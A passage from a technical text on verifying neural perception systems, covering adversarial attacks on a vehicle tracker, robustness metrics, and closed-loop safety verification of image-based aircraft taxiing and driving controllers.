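The proof covers transition systems with arbitrary costs and deviations, so a real tracker may be easier to check. The knapsack problem has a fast solution when the weights are small whole numbers, because many selections have the same total weight and a program can treat them as one. But tracks rarely merge this way. Two tracks that use the same car at step 8 usually reach that step with different estimates, so the program has to follow both.

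The tree is small enough to enumerate when attacks are short. The experiments used values of $u - l$ from 1 to 4, and each node requires only a Kalman update. The attack on the network takes more computation, but its result depends on the patch, not the track, so the program can reuse it wherever the same detection appears. Huang and colleagues consider the method effective because they run it offline, and say checking large systems during operation would need a more streamlined technique.

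### Seventeen tracks from one attack

In the published scene, the attacker can change the images at steps 6, 7 and 8 of a 20-step track. The tracker then has 11 undisturbed frames, or 8.8 seconds, to recover. The table lists all 17 tracks by cost, with deviations in pixels. The last two columns use the accumulated tolerance of 120 and the final tolerance of 1.

| Track | Cost | Accumulated deviation | Largest deviation | Final deviation | Robust | Recovers |
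|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (original) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | Yes | Yes |
| 10 | 3.10 | 24.75 | 14.53 | 0.01 | Yes | Yes |
| 11 | 6.81 | 530.24 | 53.65 | 53.65 | No | No |
| 9 | 9.91 | 115.58 | 26.05 | 0.06 | Yes | Yes |
| 8 | 10.62 | 20.54 | 14.53 | 0.01 | Yes | Yes |
| 16 | 11.65 | 5,467.95 | 936.98 | 936.98 | No | No |
| 14 | 11.72 | 38.89 | 22.83 | 0.01 | Yes | Yes |
| 17 | 11.82 | 2,430.17 | 220.95 | 210.13 | No | No |
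| 6 | 12.56 | 138.37 | 29.91 | 0.06 | No | Yes |
| 15 | 12.61 | 5,462.11 | 936.97 | 936.97 | No | No |
| 3 | 12.63 | 7.23 | 4.42 | 0.01 | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | 13.27 | 50.95 | 29.91 | 0.01 | Yes | Yes |
| 13 | 18.53 | 58.47 | 27.44 | 0.01 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 19.44 | 103.17 | 26.62 | 0.07 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 20.01 | 138.59 | 30.51 | 0.06 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 20.15 | 5,447.39 | 936.97 | 936.97 | No | No |
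| 1 | 20.32 | 529.99 | 53.65 | 53.65 | No | No |

Eight tracks exceed the accumulated tolerance. Track 11 requires the smallest attack of these, so the robustness value is 6.81. Of the nine tracks within the tolerance, only the original and track 10 require less than this, so the representative value is 3.10.

Six tracks fail to recover. Their smallest maximum deviation is 53.65 px, on tracks 1 and 11, so this is the resilience value. Among the eleven tracks that recover, track 5 has the largest maximum deviation, 30.51 px, which is the representative value.

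The preprint's formula for the deviation compares image patches, but the values in the table must be distances between estimates. A recovered track uses the same detections as the original, so comparing patches would give a final deviation of exactly 0. Most recovered tracks instead end 0.01 to 0.07 px from the original, as expected when a filter's old errors are still fading.

The choice of tolerances hardly matters in this scene. Any accumulated tolerance from 24.75 px to just under 530.24 px gives the same robustness value. The recovered tracks end within 0.07 px of the original and the lost ones end at least 53.65 px away, so any final tolerance between these limits gives the same resilience value.

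An engineer can also use the table, without setting a tolerance, to see how much damage an attacker with a limited budget can do. With a budget below 3.10, the attacker can't change the track. The worst accumulated deviation is 24.75 px for budgets from 3.10, 530.24 px from 6.81, and 5,467.95 px from 11.65. This is close to the question in the 2020 conference paper of whether an attacker of limited ability can cause more than a minor loss of precision.

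A larger disturbance doesn't necessarily do more damage. The system recovers on track 2, where the disturbance is 19.44, but loses the car on track 11, where it is about a third as large. Across the full table, lost and recovered tracks alternate up to the largest disturbances. The table therefore doesn't show the limit that Huang and colleagues infer from tracks 9, 15 and 16, where they conclude that the deviation is likely to rise sharply once the disturbance exceeds the system's endurance.

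The costs also suggest how this happens. Tracks 11 and 12 differ in cost by 6.81, as do tracks 9 and 10, 2 and 3, and 13 and 14, probably because the higher-cost track in each pair hides the same extra detection. If so, hiding that detection alone makes the tracker lose the car, but hiding it after certain other attacks does not. Track 9, whose cost is 3.10 higher than track 11's, recovers.

Another scene shows how a tracker can recover from following the wrong car. An attack at step 8, with a cost of 6.49, made the filter switch to a car in the opposite lane. The filter's velocity estimate still pointed in the target's direction, so its next prediction moved forwards while the wrong car drove the other way and left the search range. When the filter finds no detection within this range, it widens the range and is then likely to find the target again. By step 12, the estimate was back on the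 original track.

The program could shorten the search by always extending the lowest-cost unfinished track and stopping at the first completed failure, because a track's cost can't fall as the track gets longer. For the tracks in the table, it would complete tracks 12, 10 and 11 and could leave the other 14 unfinished. For resilience, it could always extend the unfinished track whose largest deviation so far is smallest, but it would have to complete all eleven recovered tracks before reaching the first failure.

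### Problems with the resilience value

On five of the six lost tracks, the largest deviation occurs at the end of the recording. The value of 53.65 px is therefore the distance between the estimate and the original track when the video stopped, not a measure of how strong an attack the tracker can withstand.

Tracks 4, 15 and 16 show how misleading this can be. Their accumulated deviations are consistent with a car moving away from the target by about 85 px per frame after the attack. If only these tracks had been lost, the resilience value would have been 936.97 px. Larger values are meant to indicate greater resilience, so the tracker would have scored 17 times higher for failures that end much further from the target. A longer recording would have raised the score even more. Taking the largest deviation over only the attacked steps, as the formula does, would avoid this.

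Huang and colleagues suggest that the system can recover if the defender monitors the track and keeps the largest deviation at or below 30.51 px. All the enumerated tracks in this scene are consistent with that. However, the deviation is the distance from the undisturbed track, which a tracker under attack doesn't have, so the limit is useful for analysing recordings but not as an alarm during operation.

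### Attack costs are only upper bounds

Huang and colleagues' robustness claim is that attacks with a cost of at most 3.10 can't push the accumulated deviation above 120 px. If the costs in the table were exact, this would hold for every attack in the tree. It would even hold for any cost limit below 6.81, because no failing track has a lower cost than that. But the costs come from attack searches, so they may not be exact.

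DeepFool treats the network's decision boundary as flat at each step, but the real boundary is curved, so the method may not cross it at the nearest point. For DeepConcolic, the cost is the distance to the closest generated test image that fools the network. Both methods find a change large enough to hide a detection, but neither proves that a smaller change wouldn't also hide it, although Huang and colleagues describe the cost as the minimum perturbation.

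The value of 6.81 is therefore reliable evidence of a failure. If the recorded changes fool the network, an attacker can make the tracker lose the car with changes of this size, so the system fails any required threshold of 6.81 or more. Whether it meets a lower threshold remains unproven, because track 10's attack, or one of the failures further down the table that needed larger changes, might have a version with much smaller changes that neither search found.

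To obtain a proof, the engineer needs a lower bound $\ell(z)$ on the cost of hiding each detection $z$. If $u(z)$ is the cost from an attack search and the minimum covers all failing tracks $\tau$, then

$$\min_{\tau} \sum_{z \text{ hidden on } \tau} \ell(z) \;\le\; \text{true robustness value} \;\le\; \min_{\tau} \sum_{z \text{ hidden on } \tau} u(z)$$

A network verifier can supply the lower bounds. For each detection, it tries to prove that the network still reports a vehicle under every change to the patch up to size $r$, which is an ordinary classification property on a small image. The engineer raises $r$ until the proof fails. Only detections that the attacker hides on failing tracks need a bound, and each needs only one, even if it appears on several tracks.

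Suppose the lower bounds add up to 4.5 for track 11, 3.9 for track 16, and more for the other failing tracks. The true robustness value then lies between 3.9 and 6.81, so a threshold of 3 holds, 7 fails, and 5 remains unknown. Track 16 determines the lower limit even though its known attack totals 11.65, so a proof must also cover failing tracks whose known attacks are large. The engineer should tighten the bounds for track 16 first.

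Summing the costs also affects what a threshold means. If the costs are Euclidean distances, changes of size 3 and 4 in two separate patches have a combined size of 5 over the whole image, but the method adds them to get 7. With $m$ hidden detections in separate patches, the summed cost can be up to $\sqrt{m}$ times the size of the whole change. If an attack hides up to four detections, a threshold of 6 therefore covers only whole-image changes up to size 3. An engineer who wants to use the norm balls from the section on perturbation sets has to make this conversion.

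Detections can also be missed without an attacker. For example, a car that stops for long enough becomes part of the median background and is no longer detected, and no pixel change measures how likely this is. A simpler option for such cases is to give every hidden detection a weight of 1, so that the same search returns the smallest number of missed detections that causes a failure. This number is exact within the model because it doesn't depend on an attack algorithm.

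### Attacks outside the tree

The tree covers attacks that hide real detections. It doesn't include false detections, such as a moving treetop that the network mistakes for a car. Huang and colleagues argue that the gate and the filter deal with most false detections, but a single one that gets through is enough for an attack to succeed.

In the example with a prediction at pixel 100, suppose background subtraction also finds a moving object at 99, which the network correctly rejects. If a change of size 2 makes the network accept it, the filter will use it immediately, because it is nearer to the prediction than the target at 102 is. The attacker doesn't have to hide anything, so this attack needs a smaller change than any of the four options in the table. One such detection does little harm, but a series that gradually moves away could pull the estimate off the car.

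An engineer can add these cases by giving each rejected candidate its own transition. The perturbation for that transition is the change needed to make the network accept the candidate, plus the change needed to hide any nearer detections. This covers only objects that background subtraction has found. An attacker who can alter the image freely could also create new candidates, because background subtraction picks out any pixels that differ enough from the background.

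Huang and colleagues also leave out shifted detections because the tracker has what they call a comprehensive mechanism against wrong positions, but they don't prove that it works. A shift can take any value within a range, so the tree can't have a transition for each one. To include shifts, each node would have to contain a set of estimates, calculated with the filter bounds from the previous section. The tree would branch wherever that set allows more than one detection to be the nearest.

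Attack timing is easier to cover. In the experiments, attacks started at steps 4 through 12 and had one of four lengths, which gives 36 combinations. The tree for the longest attack includes the shorter ones from the same starting step, because the attacker can hide nothing in some frames. One tree per starting step, or nine in total, is therefore enough for one track, provided the program compares summed costs without dividing them by attack length.

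Checking other cars and scenes requires new trees, because the results depend on the surrounding traffic. In one scene, the tracker recovered from the attack with a cost of 6.49, while in another it lost the car under an attack with a cost of 6.81. An engineer who repeats the check on many tracks should report the lowest robustness value and the share of tracks below the required threshold, since an average would hide the tracks that are easiest to attack.

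## Verifying the estimator together with the controller

Errors can build up or cancel out as the controller acts on each estimate, the robot moves, and the camera takes its next image from a new position. A bound on the estimation error is therefore not enough to determine whether the robot is safe.

Aircraft taxiing, a common test case, illustrates both effects. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, verify a system that steers a small aircraft down a runway at 5 m/s. From the image of a wing camera, a network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line, $p$ in metres, and its heading error, $\theta$ in degrees. The controller then sets the steering angle to

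$$\phi = -0.74\,\hat{p} - 0.44\,\hat{\theta}$$

The runway's edges are at −10 and 10 m. If the network always estimates the aircraft's position 4 m too far to the right, the aircraft settles 4 m to the left of the centre line. If the network instead halves every position, its error is also 4 m when the aircraft is 8 m from the centre line, but the error shrinks as the aircraft approaches the line, so the aircraft still ends up on it.

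Whether a perception network is safe also depends on the controller's settings. For small angles, position errors of up to 1 m can push the aircraft at most 1.01 m off the centre line, even if they change sign at the worst possible moments. If the controller reacted ten times as strongly to position, the aircraft would overshoot, and badly timed errors of 1 m could push it 2.4 m off.

### The closed loop and its reachable set

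At each step, the closed loop computes

$$o_t = C(s_t, w_t), \qquad \hat{s}_t = N(o_t), \qquad u_t = \pi(\hat{s}_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = f(s_t, u_t)$$

The camera $C$ turns the true state $s_t$ and the surrounding conditions $w_t$, such as the lighting, into an image. The perception network $N$ estimates the state, the controller $\pi$ chooses an action, and the dynamics $f$ give the next state. If $\mathcal{R}_0$ contains all starting states and $\mathcal{W}$ all conditions, the reachable sets are

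$$\mathcal{R}_{t+1} = \{f(s, \pi(N(C(s,w)))) : s \in \mathcal{R}_t,\; w \in \mathcal{W}\}$$

The system is safe up to step $T$ if no $\mathcal{R}_t$ contains a failure state, which for taxiing means $|p| > 10$ m. Verifiers compute enclosures of these sets, each from the previous one, so their looseness accumulates.

The taxiing system estimates its state from single images. An estimator with a Kalman filter has memory, so $s_t$ would also have to contain the filter's estimate and, unless the gain is fixed, its covariance.

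$C$ is hard to model because no formula gives the image of a real runway under all conditions. For a flat target of known shape, the image can be computed from geometry, as in the section on pose guarantees. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) builds a map from states to images out of geometric transformations, so that a verifier can bound the map's output. Other scenes need a different substitute for the camera.

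### Image generators with latent variables

Katz and colleagues replaced the camera with a neural network that generates runway images. They collected 10,000 images from a flight simulator at random positions and headings. To make verification feasible, they reduced the images to 8 by 16 grey pixels. The originals were 200 by 360 pixels and in colour, according to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024).

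Katz and colleagues then trained a conditional generative adversarial network (cGAN), in which a generator learns to produce an image for a given state while a second network learns to tell generated images from real ones. The generator also takes two latent variables, numbers without a fixed physical meaning that account for differences between images with the same position and heading, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. Because the generator was hard to verify, they trained a smaller network to imitate it.

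Connecting this smaller network to the perception network gives a single network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels. The verification then has four steps:

1. Divide the positions and headings into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells.
2. For each cell, use a network verifier to bound the steering angle over all states in the cell and all latent values.
3. Use the dynamics to find every cell the aircraft could reach next.
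4. Search these transitions for cells from which the aircraft might leave the runway.

The proof covers every starting position on the runway if the heading error is reasonably small. It is inconclusive for aircraft that start near the edge and point outwards. In a second analysis, aircraft could start anywhere between the edges with heading errors of up to 10°, and the reachable set shrank to a small region around the centre line within 16 seconds.

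These results hold only for images that the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues therefore measured how far each training image was from the nearest generated one. This check exposed a poor generator that seemed to produce only views between the dashes. A proof based on it would not have covered any image with a dash in view.

They also narrowed the latent range from ±1 to ±0.8 because their first verification results revealed unrealistic images near the limits. The narrower range excludes 36% of the latent values but barely changed the distances to the training images. An engineer who adjusts the range after seeing the results should still recheck it on new images.

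### World models without latent variables

A latent variable also makes verification harder, because the verifier has to cover its whole range at every step. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) remove the latent variable in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*. Their world model, a network that predicts what the camera would see, produces exactly one image for each state.

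Training penalises the world model more heavily for pixel errors in places where covering the image would change the controller's action. It also penalises the model when the controller acts differently on the generated image than on the real one. This second penalty improves accuracy where it matters for control, but it ties the model to one controller, so an engineer who changes the controller should check the model again.

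To verify a set of starting states, the program encloses all trajectories over 20 steps and splits any cell of starting states that it can't decide. A statistical model fitted to 1,000 simulations predicts the boundary between safe and unsafe starting states. If this boundary crosses an undecided cell, the program splits the cell there. It splits the other undecided cells along the state variable that most affects the controller's actions. The table gives the share of starting states for which the program proved that the property holds or fails.

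| Task | State variables | Time limit (CPU) | Share decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive a weak car up a hill | 2 | 400 s | 99% |
| Swing a pendulum upright | 2 | 400 s | 96% |
| Balance a pole on a cart | 4 | 800 s | 92% |
| Brake behind a stationary car | 4 | 800 s | 44% |

These proofs cover twenty steps, which is 2 seconds of braking or 0.4 seconds of balancing, much less time than the taxiing proof covers. In tests with the same verifier and starting sets, the deterministic model gave bounds on the property's margin that were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than those from a cGAN. The image generator and controller network together still caused 67% to 78% of the remaining looseness in the bounds on average, and the dynamics caused the rest.

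Geng and colleagues did not test taxiing, where modeling a single image per state would be a problem. An aircraft's heading and position across the runway do not determine whether a centerline dash is visible, so the model would leave out some real views. Adding the position along the runway to the state would fix this, but the model would still leave out changes in lighting.

### World models with physical latent variables

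*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) brings back latent variables but gives them a physical meaning. In its colour driving model, the only latent variable is the height of the sun, from 0° to 90°. The state determines the geometry of the image, and the latent variable adjusts its brightness and colour. An engineer can therefore say which conditions the proof covers, which isn't possible with the latent variables of a cGAN.

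On held-out taxiing images with pixel values from 0 to 1, the new models had a root-mean-square error of 0.032 to 0.037 per pixel, depending on their size. Katz and colleagues' small generator had an error of 0.041, although its training data included these images. Even 0.032 is more than the disturbance of 0.021 per pixel that Rober and colleagues allow in *GUARDIAN*. The comparison also uses only one generated image per state, from the middle of the latent range, so it measures how accurate a typical image is. A proof, however, requires the whole set of generated images to contain the real one.

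Akinwande and colleagues ran their verification on emergency braking in a driving simulator. A car starts up to 60 m from an obstacle at up to 30 m/s and has to stop in time. They divided these starts into 10,000 cells and treated each cell as follows:

1. Simulate 5,000 random starts and latent values to look for a collision.
2. If there is none, enclose the reachable states step by step, splitting the cell where necessary.
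3. For cells that remain undecided, bound several steps in a single calculation, which preserves the connections between them.
4. Work backwards from the collision states and check whether the forward enclosure could reach them.

| Image generator and method | GPU-hours | Proved safe | Collision found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey cGAN, Cai and colleagues | 374 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
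| Grey cGAN, Akinwande and colleagues | 1,043 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour world model, Akinwande and colleagues | 550 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

With the grey cGAN, the backward calculation accounted for more than half of the cells proved safe. Almost all the undecided cells in the last row are ones the program had not yet analysed.

Most of the collisions would happen even with perfect perception. Under full braking the car decelerates at 7.9 m/s², so it needs 57 m to stop from 30 m/s. A simple calculation shows that a collision is unavoidable from about 32% of the starting region.

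The computation took 1,043 GPU-hours, or about 43 days on one graphics card, which is long for a system with two state variables. Verification time also depends on the design of the perception network. In ten GPU-hours, the program proved 120 cells safe with a small convolutional network, but only 10 with a larger attention-based network, which Akinwande and colleagues trained at the size used in the original benchmark. The larger network's distance estimates, however, were more than twice as accurate.

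Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects their world model to the camera it replaces, and they trained and tested it only on simulated images. Their colour results also leave out rain and fog.

### Perception contracts

A perception contract avoids generating images. It is a map $M$ that gives, for each true state, the set of estimates that the perception network may return. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it with two conditions. Let $\mathcal{J}$ be a set of safe states that the robot must not leave. Then, for every state $s$ in $\mathcal{J}$:

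- **Conformance:** $N(C(s,w)) \in M(s)$ for all conditions $w$ in $\mathcal{W}$.
- **Correctness:** $f(s, \pi(\hat{s})) \in \mathcal{J}$ for all estimates $\hat{s}$ in $M(s)$.

If both hold, a robot that starts in $\mathcal{J}$ never leaves it. Correctness involves only the controller and the dynamics, so ordinary program verification can prove it regardless of the network's size.

For taxiing, a contract could allow position errors of up to 3 m and heading errors of up to 5°. A constant heading error of 1° shifts the aircraft by $0.44/0.74 \approx 0.59$ m. For small angles, an aircraft that starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead, therefore stays within about $1.01 \times (3 + 0.59 \times 5) \approx 6$ m of it. Deriving this bound requires no runway images, but one must still show that the network's errors stay within 3 m and 5°.

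Hsieh and colleagues, in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021), fit the centre of each set $M(s)$ to recorded estimates. They then choose the shape and size of the set so that the system stays safe, and check the result with CBMC, a program verifier. They don't measure how well the contract matches the real network until afterwards. The contract therefore describes the errors the controller can tolerate, which may be smaller than the errors that occur.

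Astorga, Hsieh, Madhusudan and Mitra developed the idea of perception contracts in a 2023 paper, and *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) applies it to vision-based landing. Miao and colleagues note that researchers check whether a network conforms to its contract only on recorded inputs and outputs, because the network depends on its surroundings in complex ways. In their driving simulations, a run-time correction based on contracts failed to restore safety in 12 of 45 unsafe scenarios. They attribute these failures to a lack of conformance.

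### Treating the error as an adversary

An engineer can calculate which error bounds the controller tolerates, instead of proposing a contract and checking it. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) does this with a framework called RoVer-CoRe. The framework combines the observation function, the estimator and the controller into one system whose only outside inputs are a physical disturbance $d$, such as wind, and the perceptual error $e$. The estimate is $\hat{s} = s + e$, with a limit $\bar{e}$ on each component of the error.

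An imagined adversary chooses the disturbance and the error at every moment to cause a failure. Let $l(s)$ be the distance to failure, which for taxiing is $10 - |p|$. The value of a state is the smallest distance that the adversary can force before the end time $T$:

$$V(s,t) = \min_{e(\cdot),\,d(\cdot)} \; \min_{t \le \tau \le T} l(s_\tau)$$

A value of 1.5 m means that even the worst errors can't bring the aircraft closer than 1.5 m to the runway's edge. If the value is zero or negative, those errors can make the aircraft leave the runway.

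Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes $V$ on a grid of states, working backwards from $V(s,T) = l(s)$. For a small time step $\delta$, each step is approximately

$$V(s,t) = \min\Big\{ l(s),\; \min_{e,d} V(s + \delta\,\dot{s},\; t + \delta) \Big\}$$

where $\dot{s}$ is the rate of change of the state under the chosen error and disturbance. For a simple controller, the program can find the worst error exactly. For a neural network controller, a network verifier first bounds the possible actions, and the program then lets the adversary choose any action within these bounds. This keeps the analysis on the safe side but makes it more pessimistic.

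For taxiing, Lin and colleagues used Katz and colleagues' steering gains, converted to radians. They set the error limits from the network's errors on simulated test images and gradually widened them to cover a larger share of those errors. An aircraft that starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead, provably stays on the runway for 20 seconds when the limits cover up to 99.68% of the errors. At 99.7%, it may leave the runway. The calculation used a grid of 101 × 101 × 101 points and took at most 2 seconds on a graphics card.

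The uncovered 0.32% matters because the risk accumulates over successive images. Akinwande and colleagues state that the taxiing controller updates its steering once per second, so it uses about 20 images in 20 seconds. If the errors were independent, the chance that at least one exceeded the limits would be about 6%. One such error would not necessarily push the aircraft off the runway, but the guarantee would no longer apply.

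The method also returns the errors that cause a failure, which helps explain why the failure happens. When the controller reacts too strongly to position, a wrong position estimate makes the aircraft overcorrect and leave the runway. When it reacts too strongly to heading, the estimated heading can look correct while the aircraft drifts to the side.

In the rover experiment, a lunar rover drives at 1 m/s between obstacles and estimates its motion from camera images. In the dark, the limit on the estimation error grows each second by 0.1 m in each direction and 0.02 radians in heading. Switching on the headlights resets it to zero. Lin and colleagues verified a controller that plans ahead and a neural network trained to imitate it. The network had a larger region of states from which a collision was possible, partly because it imitated the controller imperfectly and partly because the bounds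 on its actions were loose.

For comparison, they ran 10,000 random simulations of the planning controller from each grid point. The simulations missed many of the unsafe states that the reachability calculation found, because random errors rarely combine in the worst possible way.

In a simpler rover test with one obstacle, Lin and colleagues compared their method with NNV, which encloses the reachable states with geometric shapes. NNV's set of possibly unsafe states was 1.9 times as large as theirs after 0.5 seconds and 3.2 times as large after 2.5 seconds. A grid avoids this growth because it doesn't compute each enclosure from the previous one. But a grid solution is a numerical approximation, so states near the boundary of the safe region need a margin.

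### The cost of more state variables

The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables. The taxiing grid has about 1 million points, while the rover's grid, which covers three state variables and time, has 100 million. Bounding the network's actions on the rover's grid took about 30 minutes, and solving for $V$ took another 20 seconds.

A Kalman filter would add state variables. If the taxiing estimator used a fixed-gain filter that stores its own position and heading estimates, the system would have five state variables instead of three. A grid with 101 points per variable would then need about 10.5 billion points, and storing $V$ once would take 42 GB at four bytes per point. The distance along the runway doesn't affect steering or safety here, so the engineer could leave it out and reduce the grid to about 104 million points, similar to the rover's.

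One can also bound the filter's error separately, as in the section on filters, and use that bound as $\bar{e}$. This keeps the grid small, but the verification result is more pessimistic because the adversary can switch the error instantly from one extreme to the other, while a filter's error usually changes more slowly.

### Probabilities for separate scenarios

If the worst errors make every controller unsafe, an engineer may still want to know how likely a failure is. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) calculate this probability for TaxiNet, a perception network from Boeing. They divide positions and headings into a few classes and count how often the network assigns images from each class to every other class. These counts give the probability $\alpha(\hat{s} \mid s)$ that the network outputs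 the estimate $\hat{s}$ when the true state is $s$.

The probability of moving from state $s$ to $s'$ is then the total probability of all estimates that lead there:

$$P(s, s') = \sum_{\hat{s}\,:\,f(s,\pi(\hat{s})) = s'} \alpha(\hat{s} \mid s)$$

The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. Watson and colleagues build separate chains for bright and dark images, because TaxiNet classified the heading correctly in 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones. Each scenario lasts 20 steps. The table gives the highest probability of straying too far from the centre line when the aircraft has at least a 90% probability of starting in the stated position.

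| Lighting | Start on the centre line, pointing straight ahead | Start near the centre line |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% | 9.9% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% | 37.1% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% | 57.0% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% | 69.4% |
| All images pooled | 30.7% | 46.2% |

Pooling the images hides the difference between day and night. With a straight start on the centre line, the pooled figure of 30.7% is about ten times too high for a bright runway and much too low for a dark one.

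To combine scenarios, Watson and colleagues summarise each one with a matrix $A$ and a vector $b$. For each starting state, $A$ gives the probability of ending in each safe state, and $b$ gives the probability of failure. The failure vector for two successive scenarios is $b_1 + A_1 b_2$. Computing all the taxiing summaries took 80 seconds, and combining them takes almost no time.

A simpler rule applies if the order of the scenarios is unknown. Suppose each scenario fails with probability at most $\epsilon$ from any starting distribution that meets a given condition, and the resulting distribution also meets that condition. Then the probability of a failure in $k$ scenarios is at most $1 - (1-\epsilon)^k$. The paper's worked example has two starting states, with failure probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, and allows up to 70% of starts in either one. It gives $\epsilon = 0.15$, but a 70/30 split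 gives $0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.17$. With this corrected value, the bound for two scenarios is 31%, close to the exact worst case of 30%.

This method works for a network of any size because it only has to run the network, not analyse it. However, the probabilities are only as accurate as the counts used to estimate them. If the network never made a certain mistake in the dataset, the model assigns that mistake a probability of zero.

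The chain also assumes that errors at successive steps are independent once the state is known. Suppose an aircraft leaves the runway after ten wrong estimates in a row, and 10% of estimates are wrong. If errors are independent, the chance that ten given estimates are all wrong is one in ten billion. If one long shadow spoils all ten images, that chance could be as high as 10%.

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) addresses the related problem that the robot may face conditions that differ from those in the dataset. It treats the distribution of conditions as unknown, builds a perception model from sample runs, and separately validates the guarantee for the deployment environment.

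### What each method assumes about the runway

| Method | What must be true of the real images | What could break the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| cGAN (Katz and colleagues) | Some allowed latent value reproduces each image, at least closely enough to give the same steering | A skid mark that the training images don't contain |
| Deterministic world model (Geng and colleagues) | Images from the same state lead to the same action | A centre-line dash that comes into view |
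| Stochastic world model (Akinwande and colleagues) | The physical latent variables explain all differences that affect steering | Rain, if only the sun's height varies |
| Perception contract (Hsieh and colleagues) | The estimate for every image lies in the allowed set | A glare that shifts the estimate by 5 m when the contract allows 3 m |
| RoVer-CoRe (Lin and colleagues) | The estimation errors stay within fixed limits | An error from the 0.32% of the test data outside the limits |
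| Scenario model (Watson and colleagues) | Errors occur as often as in the dataset and independently at each step | A shadow that spoils many images in a row |

The image generators let engineers verify the actual perception network, including its response to images that nobody has recorded. The contract and RoVer-CoRe need only limits on the network's errors, so they also work with networks too large to verify. An engineer can combine the two approaches by proving an error limit for each region of states with a generator and a network verifier, then using these limits in RoVer-CoRe. The proof would still depend on the generated images, but the engineer could change the controller and rerun RoVer-CoRe without verifying the network again.

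## Using a failed check: redesign and run-time monitoring

When a check fails, the verifier usually returns a counterexample, such as an attacked track on which the tracker loses its car. After confirming that the real network fails on the disturbed images, the engineer needs to find which part of the system to repair. Replaying the track with one part changed at a time often identifies it.

### Finding the part to repair

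Suppose an attacker hides the target for two frames and the filter switches to a neighbouring car. The engineer can replay the track with the target still hidden, but make the filter skip its correction instead of using the neighbour's detection. If the filter finds the target again when it reappears, the association rule caused the loss. The engineer can then change the rule so that it doesn't pass the neighbour's detection to the target's filter.

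If the prediction has drifted so far that the returning target lies outside the gate, the motion model is at fault. The engineer can add a turn rate to the state or use a road map to predict where the car will go. Increasing the process noise $Q$ would widen the gate, but more neighbouring cars would then fall inside it.

If a barely visible change can hide the target, the network is the weak part. The engineer can retrain it on disturbed images like those in the counterexample, but must then bound its output again because retraining may create failures on other images.

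Sometimes a check fails only because its tolerance is wrong. In the 17-track scene from the aerial video, two tracks accumulated about 138 px of deviation, above the limit of 120 px, but both strayed by at most about 30 px and returned to within 0.06 px of the original. If the planner can tolerate a 30 px deviation for a few frames, the engineer can switch to the per-step limit and recovery deadline recommended earlier.

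### Redesigning the aerial tracker

Huang and colleagues traced most of their tracker's failures to missed detections, which widen the search range until another car falls inside it. They added a run-time monitor and extra filters.

The monitor compares the trace $\tau_k$ of the position part of the covariance with its value one step earlier:

$$\Gamma_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \tau_k \le \tau_{k-1} \\ 0 & \text{if } \tau_k > \tau_{k-1} \end{cases}$$

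A value of 0 raises an alarm. The trace normally levels off but grows when the filter skips a correction. In the earlier scalar example, the variance after a skipped correction is 25 instead of 12.5.

On its own, this monitor is easy to evade. In that example, the attacker could make the filter use the car at pixel 108 or the one at 113, and the variance would still be 12.5. Only the hardest attack, which hides all three cars, makes the variance grow. The monitor also raises an alarm at every natural missed detection. Huang and colleagues show the uncertainty curve for one car with and without an attack, but give no false-alarm rate.

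The extra filters, which they call joint Kalman filters, follow the vehicles near the target. In each frame, the program does the following:

1. It computes how likely each detection is under each filter's prediction.
2. It assigns detections to filters one to one, starting with the most likely pair and respecting the gates.
3. It updates all the filters.
4. It starts a new filter for an unassigned detection near the target if another unassigned detection was close to that position one frame earlier.
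5. It drops filters whose vehicles are now far from the target.

Suppose the car at 108 has its own filter, which predicted 107.5. When the attacker hides the target, the car's detection is 0.5 px from the car filter's prediction and 8 px from the target filter's. If both filters are equally uncertain, the program assigns the detection to the car's filter. The target's filter skips its correction and stays at 100, 1 px from its undisturbed estimate of 101. The skipped correction also makes its variance grow, which triggers the alarm. With a single filter, the program would have used the car's detection to correct the target's estimate, moving it to 104 without triggering the alarm.

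Huang and colleagues repeated the check on the 17-track scene with both changes. All 16 attacked tracks disappeared, leaving only the original, and the robustness value rose from 6.81 to infinity.

"Infinite" here means that the search had no failing track left to minimise over. The search covered one track in one scene, with attacks that hide detections at three steps, and left out false and shifted detections. Some failing tracks disappeared because the monitor flagged them, but an alarm doesn't move the estimate back to the right car. The target's filter could also use a detection from a car that first appears during the attack, because starting a filter for the new car takes two frames.

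The resilience value stayed at 53.65 px, although the formula should give infinity here too, because with no attacked track left, no track fails to recover. The reported value appears to come from the old tracks. Huang and colleagues explain that a filter that has switched to the wrong car has lost its information about the target, so the redesign can't help it return. This is plausible, but the resilience value doesn't measure it. The engineer could test it by starting the redesigned tracker on the wrong car and repeating the earlier recovery test with clean images.

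To improve resilience, they suggest using the vehicles' appearance and the road network. They also suggest treating a shrinking covariance as evidence of recovery, but the covariance also shrinks when the tracker is following the wrong car.

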